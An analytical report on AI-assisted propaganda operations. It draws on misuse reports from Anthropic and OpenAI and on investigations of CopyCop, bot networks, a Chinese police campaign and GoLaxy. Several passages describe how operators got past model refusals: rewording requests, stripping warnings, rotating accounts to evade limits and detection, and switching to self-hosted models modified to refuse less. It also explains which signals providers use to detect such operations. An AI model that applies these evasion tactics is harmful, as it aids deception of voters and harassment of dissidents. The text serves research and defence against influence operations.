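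The researchers measured how much further the users' average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, moved towards the campaign's goal when the operators were present. The difference was 0.13 for both trust in Russia and eating insects, and 0.34 for distrust of institutions. They did not grade the quality of the campaign directly.

A formula produced these changes. When a user saw a relevant post, the judge rated how persuasive it was, which way it leaned and how confident the judge was in that reading. The change in the user's opinion was then:

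persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

In an invented example, a post scores 0.6 for persuasiveness, the user's trust in the source is 0.5, the judge's confidence is 0.8, and both weights are 1. If the update rate is 0.1, the user's opinion moves by 0.024 points. If the rate is 0.2, it moves by 0.048. The size of the result therefore depends on a setting that the researchers chose. Repeating the simulation 13 times shows that the result is stable within the simulator, but cannot show whether real people would react the same way.

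The conditions also favored the campaign. One account in eleven belonged to an operator, and about half of the users interacted with an operator's account. On a network with 100 million ordinary users, the same ratio would require 10 million fake accounts. The researchers leave platform moderation and counter-campaigns to future work, although these are among the main obstacles to a real operation.

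By the end of the runs against public institutions, 43% of the measured posts by ordinary users were about the target topic. The researchers did not measure this share in the runs without operators, so it is unclear how much of the discussion the campaign caused.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulator is useful for comparing alternatives under fixed assumptions, such as two ways of ranking posts or two methods of finding coordinated accounts. It could also compare an open-weight operator with a closed one, but the researchers did not do so. The study shows that an open model can act out every role in a simulated campaign, but it provides no evidence of added risk.

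### Running an operation without people

Olejnik concluded in 2025 that fully automated influence operations were already technically feasible, but the experiment had automated only the writing and grading of replies, which leaves out much of an operation's work. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a broader test, in which closed models had to plan and run a multi-step campaign without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. On an updated version of the test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 without its refusal training was still well below the level needed to run an operation alone.

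For open-weight models, the results without safeguards are more relevant. Because open models lag closed ones by only a short time, by December 2026 some could probably do about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of April. Agent campaigns reported by *The New York Times* suggest that operators may not need full autonomy. Anthropic's published results cover only its own models, so they do not measure how well the models a propagandist could already download perform these tasks.

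## Reports from companies that run closed models

Laboratory tests show what models can write, but not who uses them for propaganda or how far the results spread. Companies that run closed models have some evidence on both questions, because they can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024, and Anthropic has done so since 2025.

### How a provider finds an operation

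A request for propaganda often looks harmless. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and is now an investigator at OpenAI, gave an example at a June event held by OpenAI (2026). A voter might ask ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate, and someone working for the Chinese police might ask for almost exactly the same tweet. OpenAI could refuse both only by refusing all political writing, so its investigators look for deception by the person behind the account.

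Investigators consider which language a user writes in, when the user is active, which topics come up and what users tell the model about themselves. In one Chinese operation, users wrote instructions in Chinese during Beijing office hours but wanted posts that sounded as if ordinary Americans had written them. Many honest people also use a chatbot to write in a second language, so investigators have to consider innocent explanations and get internal approval before they act. AI agents do much of the searching and discard many false alarms before a person looks at a case.

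Organised operations also tend to repeat themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators who gave Claude the same political doctrine, almost word for word, in hundreds of sessions. Others used software that requested text in batches of a fixed size. Nimmo said that an operation running hundreds of fake profiles through one customer account is alarming but also produces a strong signal.

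Some cases begin with a tip from another company. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender, and a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian operation in Africa. Investigators then search the internet for text that matches the model's output. A match can connect a customer to a website or profile, whose other posts may lead to more accounts.

A social media company usually discovers an operation once its posts are circulating. A model's owner may see it earlier, while the operators are still planning, choosing targets and writing drafts. But the owner cannot follow the text after it leaves the service. Anthropic relies on public searches, data from other companies and press reports to find out what happened next.

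### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operator | Target | Main use of Claude | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking media coordinator | Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff management | 4 |
| French advertising agency | Readers on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
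| Turkish technology company | Malaysian voters | Software for targeting voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Four accounts tied to Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iranians and foreign audiences | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | 3 |
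| One person in Bangladesh | Rural Bangladeshis | Invented news for videos | 3 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition movement | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonating an activist and profiling possible recruits | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Kenyans | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN bodies and the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, dossiers and testimony for other people to deliver | 3 |

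Anthropic traced the fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operators registered the sites' web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and made the sites look like independent local newsrooms, with invented reporters. They gave each site a matching account on X and used more than 250 other fake accounts to comment. They used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Their instructions specified the format, length and number of links, so that software could publish the articles automatically and the sites would rank higher in search results.

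The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, nearly as many as the imagined state agency in the earlier example wanted each month. Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with them. This supports the sceptics' view that such operations are limited by a shortage of readers rather than text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic intervened before the sites had built an audience and couldn't count everyone who arrived through a search engine and left without commenting.

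It is also unclear who paid for the articles. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm this and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The 318 articles about Congo made up less than 4% of the total. The rest may have served other clients or made the sites look like real newspapers.

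The Central African operation reached far more people because it already had a radio station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017. A Russian-speaking coordinator in Bangui, the capital, chose the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points. Claude turned them into scripts and posts that sounded like a local journalist had written them. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four because the station broadcast this material every day, Telegram channels spread it and local news outlets carried it.

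Claude also helped manage the station's employees. It wrote contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, drew up criteria for scoring their articles, and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. In several of the nine cases, operators used Claude for administration or programming that would otherwise have taken a team. Persuasion experiments do not measure this kind of help, which may be where a stronger model makes the most difference.

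The station had been on the air for years before the coordinator could have used Claude, and an employer with Russian state backing could have paid local writers instead. The Category Four rating therefore reflects the station's audience much more than the model's contribution. Anthropic also noticed across the nine cases that the content that reached the most real people reached them through state media.

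A Bangladeshi operator worked alone, using a program that prompted Claude for a fixed batch of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube a month ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and the operator wanted them to be simple enough for villagers to follow. The operator wrote in a message that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

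The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Each account handled only three or four batches on average, so losing one would have done little to slow the operator. Anthropic has built detection methods for this operator's habits because it expects the operator to return.

Anthropic rated this operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they spread further. The French network also failed to spread beyond its own sites and accounts, and Anthropic rated it Category Two. The difference in ratings seems to depend on whether the Bangladeshi channels count as separate communities, so the ratings are little help in judging which operation had more influence.

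### What refusals stopped

Claude refused the Central African coordinator's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected someone, since a vague accusation is less dangerous to any particular person. But when Claude pointed out that the scoring of employees was politically weighted, the coordinator described the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them.

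Other operators also reworded their requests. The Turkish company wanted dossiers with invented allegations against a Malaysian opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused several requests fully or partly. The company's staff then softened the wording and kept working towards the same product. In another case, Claude warned that claims for Russian state media were unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

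OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but wrote the comments on electricity prices that the same group of accounts requested. It also refused to help a user linked to the Chinese police plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Refusals seem to work best when the harm is obvious from the request, and most of the work in these operations could be done without requests of that kind. An open-weight model without safeguards would have made little difference to the tweets or the fake local news, which Claude was already writing. It would have mattered more for the list of supposed militants. People who gave up after a refusal would rarely appear in these reports, so refusals may prevent more harm than the cases suggest.

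### OpenAI's reports from June to October 2026

OpenAI described five operations in three reports. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) appeared in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October.

| Month | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
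| June | "Data Center Bandwagon", probably a private Chinese company with provincial government clients | Comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills | Very few views on some posts |
| June | "Tech and Tariffs", probably Chinese | Comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy | Category One |
| August | Russian promoters of a supposed research institute | Social media posts linking to the institute's website | Low Category Three |
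| October | "Dark Clark", Russian | Reports to a superior | Category Five |
| October | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian | Improving articles and pitching them to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

The data centre campaign joined a real American argument about who pays for the electricity that AI uses. Its accounts on X posed as Americans and posted cartoons and comments beside links to genuine news stories. Albert Zhang, an OpenAI investigator, said at the June event that some of the posts had about three views. He suspected that these came from himself, Nimmo and the operator checking that the post had appeared. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two June campaigns 1 and 2.

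The August case involved the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be based in Israel. Its website published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The operators used AI only to promote the site, not to write its articles, but the posts they generated with ChatGPT led OpenAI to the whole operation. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Most posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

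The Russian operation in the October report was more ambitious. Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* how the operation recruited people in Latin America to work for a "Social Research Center", where they apparently did honest research without knowing that Russians controlled it. The operators used the centre as a front while they tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

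According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first disrupted operation that OpenAI had placed in Category Five. But its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports gave investigators information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

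The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the prose and write the pitches. One outlet that ran their work had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. AI may have helped distribute the articles by making editors more likely to accept them, although Antoniuk's account does not show how many pitches would have succeeded without it.

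Of these five operations, the ones that relied on ChatGPT to write social media posts reached the fewest people. The most successful made more use of employees, forged leaks and news outlets. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the October operations probably also had more skilled operators. OpenAI said both October operations resembled complex influence operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

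### Seven tweets from one prompt

Operations differ in money, skill, topic and timing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI-written text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains an unusually clean comparison from an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food". The operation served Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, and also supplied posts to accounts with no declared connection to it.

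A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. OpenAI later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827.

The same model wrote all the tweets from the same instructions, so differences in AI use cannot explain why one had more than 2,600 times as many views as another. OpenAI concluded that follower counts more likely explained the difference. They may not explain all of it, since the larger account got about one view for every four followers and the smaller about one for every fifteen. The tweets were also worded differently, and the operators may have given the best one to the largest account.

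All six tweets were AI-written, so the comparison does not show whether human writers would have attracted more or fewer views. Views also do not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and many of the larger account's followers may have already agreed with the tweet. The comparison does illustrate how little a model affects the size of an audience, since an operator who replaced ChatGPT with an open-weight model would still need the account with 600,000 followers.

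The February report also shows that the Breakout Scale can rank a smaller operation above a larger one. OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top of Category Three, although Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. It placed two other operations at the low end of Category Four because they had got articles onto news websites. One of them promoted an alleged cult leader in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically attracted fewer than ten reactions. The other invented an academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose articles appeared on African news sites, and its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

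### What central control achieves

A ban can disrupt an operation much more than the cost models assume. Musser set the penalty at no more than two hours' wages. At the June event, Nimmo described a 2024 operation that ran what looked like hundreds of fake profiles through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's ban stopped the operation for about ten weeks, because everything depended on that connection. The Bangladeshi operator, with 29 accounts, did not depend on a single connection. The penalty depends heavily on how an operation is organised, and operators can reduce it by preparing replacements.

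Companies that run closed models can also read operators' instructions and internal reports, which can reveal who ordered the work, how the staff are organised and what they are planning. Iranian users hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and job titles to Claude. Companies can use such details to warn each other, social media platforms and the authorities, and some of the details eventually become public.

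After an earlier tip from OpenAI about a scam centre in Cambodia, Meta removed many more accounts than OpenAI had identified, then sent back leads that helped OpenAI find other centres. Nimmo also said that quite a few of the influence operations OpenAI exposed had never been reported before. Operators who started using ChatGPT to avoid mistakes in English had given another team of investigators a chance to find them.

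Even so, some of these operations ran for months. On 11 September 2025, sites in the French network published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network must have run for at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared. OpenAI identified articles by the fake Iranian journalists from as early as July 2025 and as late as October 2026, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT the whole time. Companies can detect an operation before it publishes anything, but several of these had published a great deal before they were detected.

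Banned operators can also move to a competitor. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. More recently, Anthropic connected the Central African coordinator to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind its October 2026 case in Latin America. When companies share leads, switching models becomes riskier for operators, but only if the next model's owner can also monitor its use.

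State-linked groups keep using American closed models despite these risks. OpenAI could not determine why the Chinese operators in its June report did so when capable Chinese models were free to download. They may have preferred the American models' quality or convenience, or thought they would not be caught. Their choice makes monitoring more valuable in practice than Musser's formula implies. Public reports could reduce that value if operators learn from them to be more careful.

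### Missing cases and commercial interests

The companies can count only the operations they catch. By June 2026, OpenAI had reported 61 cases of misuse, including scams and hacking. If it had caught 90% of such cases, it would have missed about 7, but if it had caught 10%, it would have missed about 550. The reports don't show which figure is closer, so an increase in reported cases could reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

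The cases these companies catch may also be unrepresentative. An operator who writes in Russian while posing as an American is easier to identify than one who writes about local politics in a local language. Operators who describe their employer to a chatbot are also much easier to investigate. Anthropic found seven of its nine cases through its own investigations and two through outside tips. One of those tips led to the Central African operation, the only one it placed in Category Four. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable or new rather than typical.

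Each company also sees only part of an operation's work. Nimmo called OpenAI's view "our little slice of the AI world". The operator behind the invented academic used Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, and the Bangladeshi operator must have used another tool to make pictures. If operators also run an open-weight model, the company that owns the closed one learns this only if the operators mention it. The reports cover closed models almost exclusively because those are the models the companies can see being used, so the reports can't show whether propagandists use closed models more often than open ones.

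OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in how readers interpret the evidence. They sell access to closed models, and each report presents monitoring as a reason to trust them. If an operation reached few people, early detection can look successful, and if it reached many, monitoring can look necessary. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the June report, which concerned covert criticism of data centres, because it wants to build them. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was not a neutral party, but also that the report did not attribute American opposition to data centres to foreign propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that the concerns existed before the campaign and that the campaign had little effect.

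The reports also contain facts that are awkward for the companies, such as the 8,913 articles and the reworded requests. Both companies name some of the websites or accounts they find, so outsiders can check part of the evidence. In October 2024, OpenAI rated a Russian operation called "Stop News" Category Three, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged. These investigators could check the claim because the websites were public, but outsiders cannot check what a company reports about its customers' conversations in the same way.

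## Investigations of operations that host their own models

To identify which self-hosted model wrote a text, investigators have to rely on stray phrases in what the operators publish, traces on their servers, leaked files and the operators' own boasts. This evidence is less complete than the records of a company that hosts a model for its users, but it has linked several operations to open-weight models. In each case, the operators may have needed an open model, found it convenient, or been able to get much the same result without one.

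### DCWeekly and a closed model

The best-documented case is Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that planted stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. An early site in the network, DCWeekly, posed as a Washington news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional layout. It helped launch more than a dozen fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. Most of the site's articles were there to make it look like a real newspaper.

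*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when the operators changed how they made these background articles. The researchers collected a nearly complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that date, a model rewrote each article, and most of the originals came from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

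Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch as before. The researchers excluded two unusually slow months just before the switch, as including them would have made the increase look larger.

Copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it, so the increase probably came from having more suitable articles to use. Operators who only copy need originals that already have the right slant, and few sites supply them, whereas a model can add the slant to an ordinary news report. Some articles still contained generated notes describing the model's instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans over Democrats. The operators also used the model to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose between them. Musser's cost model compares AI with posts written by people, so it doesn't account for this advantage over copying.

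Wack and colleagues also found that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch. Their main measure rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it averages how many topics each article mixes, so it could rise without the site as a whole becoming more varied. The wider choice of sources is better evidence. Guns and crime also became more prominent, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

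To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output without a measurable loss of quality, although a test with ten articles from each period could miss a small loss.

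The study has other limits. The operators may have changed something else in September 2023, such as their staff or budget. Participants received the articles directly, whereas real readers had to find the site. The study compares AI with copying, so it can't show how a closed model compares with an open one. It does show that a closed model was good enough for this job, and that OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the operators during the ten weeks the data cover.

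### CopyCop's own servers

The BBC exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, and the operators soon set up similar sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, calls the network CopyCop and counts more than 300 new websites in 2025. They include 94 aimed at Germany's February election, at least 141 that posed as French news outlets and 35 written for Americans. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

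Its analysts concluded that the network had stopped relying on companies such as OpenAI and was running modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. They had four main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An article from February 2025 contained a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023 | A model of about Llama 3's age, since Meta gives March 2023 for that model | Models often get this date wrong |
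| In March 2025, a web address tied to Dougan hosted a login page for software that people use with self-hosted models | Dougan had a private model available | Does not connect the model to any article |
| Dougan showed a French television crew a program that calls software for running models locally | The same | Dougan chose what to show |
| Dougan said he used a modified Llama model and did not rely on commercial services | Close to a confession | He may have been boasting |

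Each piece of evidence is weak alone, but the pieces come from different sources and support the same conclusion. Using terms from a US intelligence standard, the analysts judged that the network almost certainly (at least 95% probability) used language models to rewrite news, very likely (80% to 95%) hosted them itself, and likely (55% to 80%) used a version of Llama 3. They were least sure which version, and picked two candidates partly because these were the most popular. The claim that the GRU helped pay for the servers comes from The Washington Post and the US Treasury, and Recorded Future offers no separate evidence of the payments.

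Modifying a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following other instructions, and Recorded Future thought this probably made it harder for CopyCop to publish without mistakes. The operators seem to have wanted articles in a fixed format that software could process, but some pages contained generated requests for clearer instructions. An article from June 2025 about a supposed Russian plan to attack Ukrainian cities ended with a generated statement that its tone was objective.

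It is less clear that the modification caused these errors. Similar notes appeared in GPT-3's text on DCWeekly in 2023, and nobody has compared how often they occurred with each model. The operators evidently did not proofread in either period. The model that Recorded Future suspects CopyCop used is also old and small, with 8 billion weights. In Macko's tests, an unmodified Llama model of that size produced a lot of unwanted text, while a newer open model half as large produced almost none. CopyCop could probably have avoided most of the errors by switching to a newer model.

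Recorded Future described CopyCop's improvements since 2024 as marginal. Besides hosting its own models, the network had started to copy its sites to extra web addresses so that they would survive removal, and to make videos that looked like television news. It had also added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which would have been harder to write without a language model. But only 6 of the 35 American sites had published one of the network's invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published only rewritten news.

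The stories that did reach people mostly involved fake videos, forged documents and supposed whistleblowers, and were spread by friendly influencers. Recorded Future found that the stories regularly reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale, and had reached Category Five before. According to a review of the 2024 American elections, republished by the AI Incident Database, CopyCop reached a mass audience more successfully than any other Russian operation the review covered. The self-hosted model wrote the background for these stories. Without it, the sites would have looked emptier, but the influencers could still have posted the videos.

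CopyCop did not need an open-weight model, since it had already done the same work with a closed one. Dougan said he wanted a different model because existing ones were biased. At an event in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that no good model existed for amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. The complaint is a little surprising, because GPT-3 had followed instructions to criticise American support for Ukraine. OpenAI's later models may have refused such instructions more often, or Dougan may have been hoping that someone in the audience would pay for a Russian model. A private server would also appeal to an operator whom journalists have already named, because no AI company can shut it down. Recorded Future does not establish when the network switched, or whether OpenAI had banned it first.

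Dougan has said openly that he also wants large numbers of articles so that AI models will absorb pro-Russian material, either in training or when they search the web. A stray sentence at the end of an article may not matter much for that purpose, so a cheap, unreliable model could be good enough.

### A bot network that changed models

Another group of operators made a similar switch midway through an American election campaign. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) traced at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times that year, always in reply to other users. The accounts supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also replied to posts about sport, probably as camouflage. Linvill and Warren thought the operator was more likely to be a domestic political group than a foreign state.

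Stray text again revealed which models the operation used. In May 2024 one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by saying it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June onwards, replies often included the name of an open-weight model that its maker had modified to refuse less. This is stronger evidence than CopyCop's date, because a model is unlikely to name itself after an obscure competitor. Kai-Cheng Yang of Northeastern University, an outside researcher, reviewed the findings for NBC News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* and supported them.

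Linvill and Warren do not say where the second model ran. The operators may have hosted it themselves or paid a company that hosts open models. The case is good evidence that the operators switched from a closed model to an open one, but much weaker evidence that they hosted it themselves.

The network's output rose markedly from the middle of June, while the number of accounts kept growing at the same pace. Fewer refusals may have allowed each account to post more, but the debate between Trump and Joe Biden in late June also gave the accounts far more to reply to. The timing fits both explanations, but it shows that changing models did not slow the network for long.

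By mid-September, all of these posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical post had several dozen views because it appeared under a post that people were already reading. An average of 40 views per post would total about 5 million, though many may have come from the same people, and some people probably scrolled past. Linvill doubted that the posts would sway many voters on their own, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024).

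An open model was probably a convenience here too. The network had worked with OpenAI's model for months, and DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes similar accounts that apparently still used an OpenAI model in November. Those accounts occasionally posted refusals or argued with themselves, and one contradicted a claim by Elon Musk about election fraud. An operator would avoid some of this embarrassment by using a model with fewer restrictions, although the modified model in the Clemson case also posted at least one refusal. Nobody outside the operation knows why it switched. OpenAI might know whether it had banned the operators, but declined to comment to NBC News.

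### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In the Takaichi case, the operators clearly went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to the Chinese police asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The plan involved fake accounts that would complain about the cost of living, accuse Takaichi of far-right sympathies and stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

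The progress report listed hashtags, one of which OpenAI's investigators found in posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October onward. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI found no sign that its own models had made them. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The posts that OpenAI could still find had hardly any audience. The most popular YouTube video had four views, and the most popular Pixiv image had 108.

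There is little evidence that the police replaced ChatGPT with an open-weight model. In a monthly report, the user claimed that police teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. Other updates described AI that ran locally and helped with monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, and nothing it published connects either model to the Takaichi campaign. The user also mentioned 300 human operators in the province, who could have planned the campaign and written the posts themselves.

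*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) makes the claim about local models more believable. It presents military procurement documents that show the Chinese army adopting DeepSeek, but these are far from proof that this police unit used it for propaganda. As far as outsiders can tell, the open models were incidental to the campaign against Takaichi. The refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and any delay may have had other causes.

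The same user supplied rare figures on reach. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. The figures cover the unit's wider work rather than this campaign, and OpenAI could not check them. They are still fairly credible, because someone reporting on their own unit has more reason to exaggerate its success than to hide it.

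Shares and comments are a poor measure of some of this work, however, because much of it aimed to silence people. The user described operators filing thousands of false complaints against a dissident's X account, spreading a fake obituary for another, and posing as American immigration officials to frighten a third. X had restricted the first dissident's account by November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm why. Such harassment can do serious harm without persuading anyone. It depends more on staff and persistence than on good writing, so an open model may add little to it.

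The police unit's use of ChatGPT is odd if it really had capable models of its own. It sent confidential reports on covert operations to an American company just to improve the prose.

### GoLaxy's leaked files

The case of GoLaxy, a Beijing data company, has attracted the most dramatic descriptions. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to the company's internal files in April 2025. He brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very sceptical. The two later released the 399 pages as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the source appears to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

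In the files, GoLaxy promotes a "Smart Propaganda System" that profiles social media users, writes messages for them and spreads the messages through fake accounts. The company claims to have tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions between the parties. It also tried to build support for China's Covid policies by amplifying praise from Elon Musk through fake Facebook accounts, with little apparent effect.

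Goldstein and Benson called this kind of propaganda operational and sophisticated in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay first published in The New York Times and then in The Salt Lake Tribune. They described AI personas that hold conversations and adapt to each person, but acknowledged that the files contain no examples of such conversations. Reporters at The New York Times could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically, or whether its campaigns had worked. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections.

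Accounts of DeepSeek's role at GoLaxy also differ. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy created its personas with tools that included DeepSeek's open reasoning model, though Axios could not verify the documents. The New York Times, citing the company's website, reports only that GoLaxy had begun to use DeepSeek in its public platform, which may not be the propaganda system.

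The dates are evidence against the broader claim. Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 or 2023. Stoyanovich (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, dates the launch of DeepSeek's assistant to January 2025, the month the company also released its reasoning model, R1. That was a year after the Taiwanese election and more than four years after the Hong Kong law. GoLaxy therefore can't have used R1 in the campaigns that made the files famous, though it may have used it since.

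Later readings of the files are more cautious. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly for domestic government clients. She found that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be largely in testing and that most products relied on human operators. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. To avoid detection, it had to make each persona behave like a separate person with a separate device, which slowed its expansion.

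Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, reached a similar conclusion about the bottleneck. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the group could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Two were connected to the company's engineers, whose names and photographs appear in the files. There may be many more, but four is a small number compared with claims of an army.

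There is somewhat better evidence for GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state than for its technical claims. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says only that GoLaxy "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, but former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming such partnerships.

DeepSeek was therefore incidental to GoLaxy's known campaigns, though open models may matter more to the industry in future. Ohlberg reports that Chinese firms now build products on R1, and that people with the language skills for work abroad are scarce. An open-weight model eases that shortage, and a firm that serves security agencies can run it without sending anything to an American company. It helps much less with keeping fake accounts active, which was the problem GoLaxy's staff complained of.

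### Why operators change models

CopyCop and the pro-Trump network kept operating after they left OpenAI's models, and the Chinese police campaign continued after a model refused to help. This fits Musser's prediction that monitoring becomes less effective once propagandists have an open alternative. But the cases do not show that monitoring caused the networks to leave. They could have left because of bans, refusals, price or a preference for a different political slant, and only Dougan has publicly given a reason.

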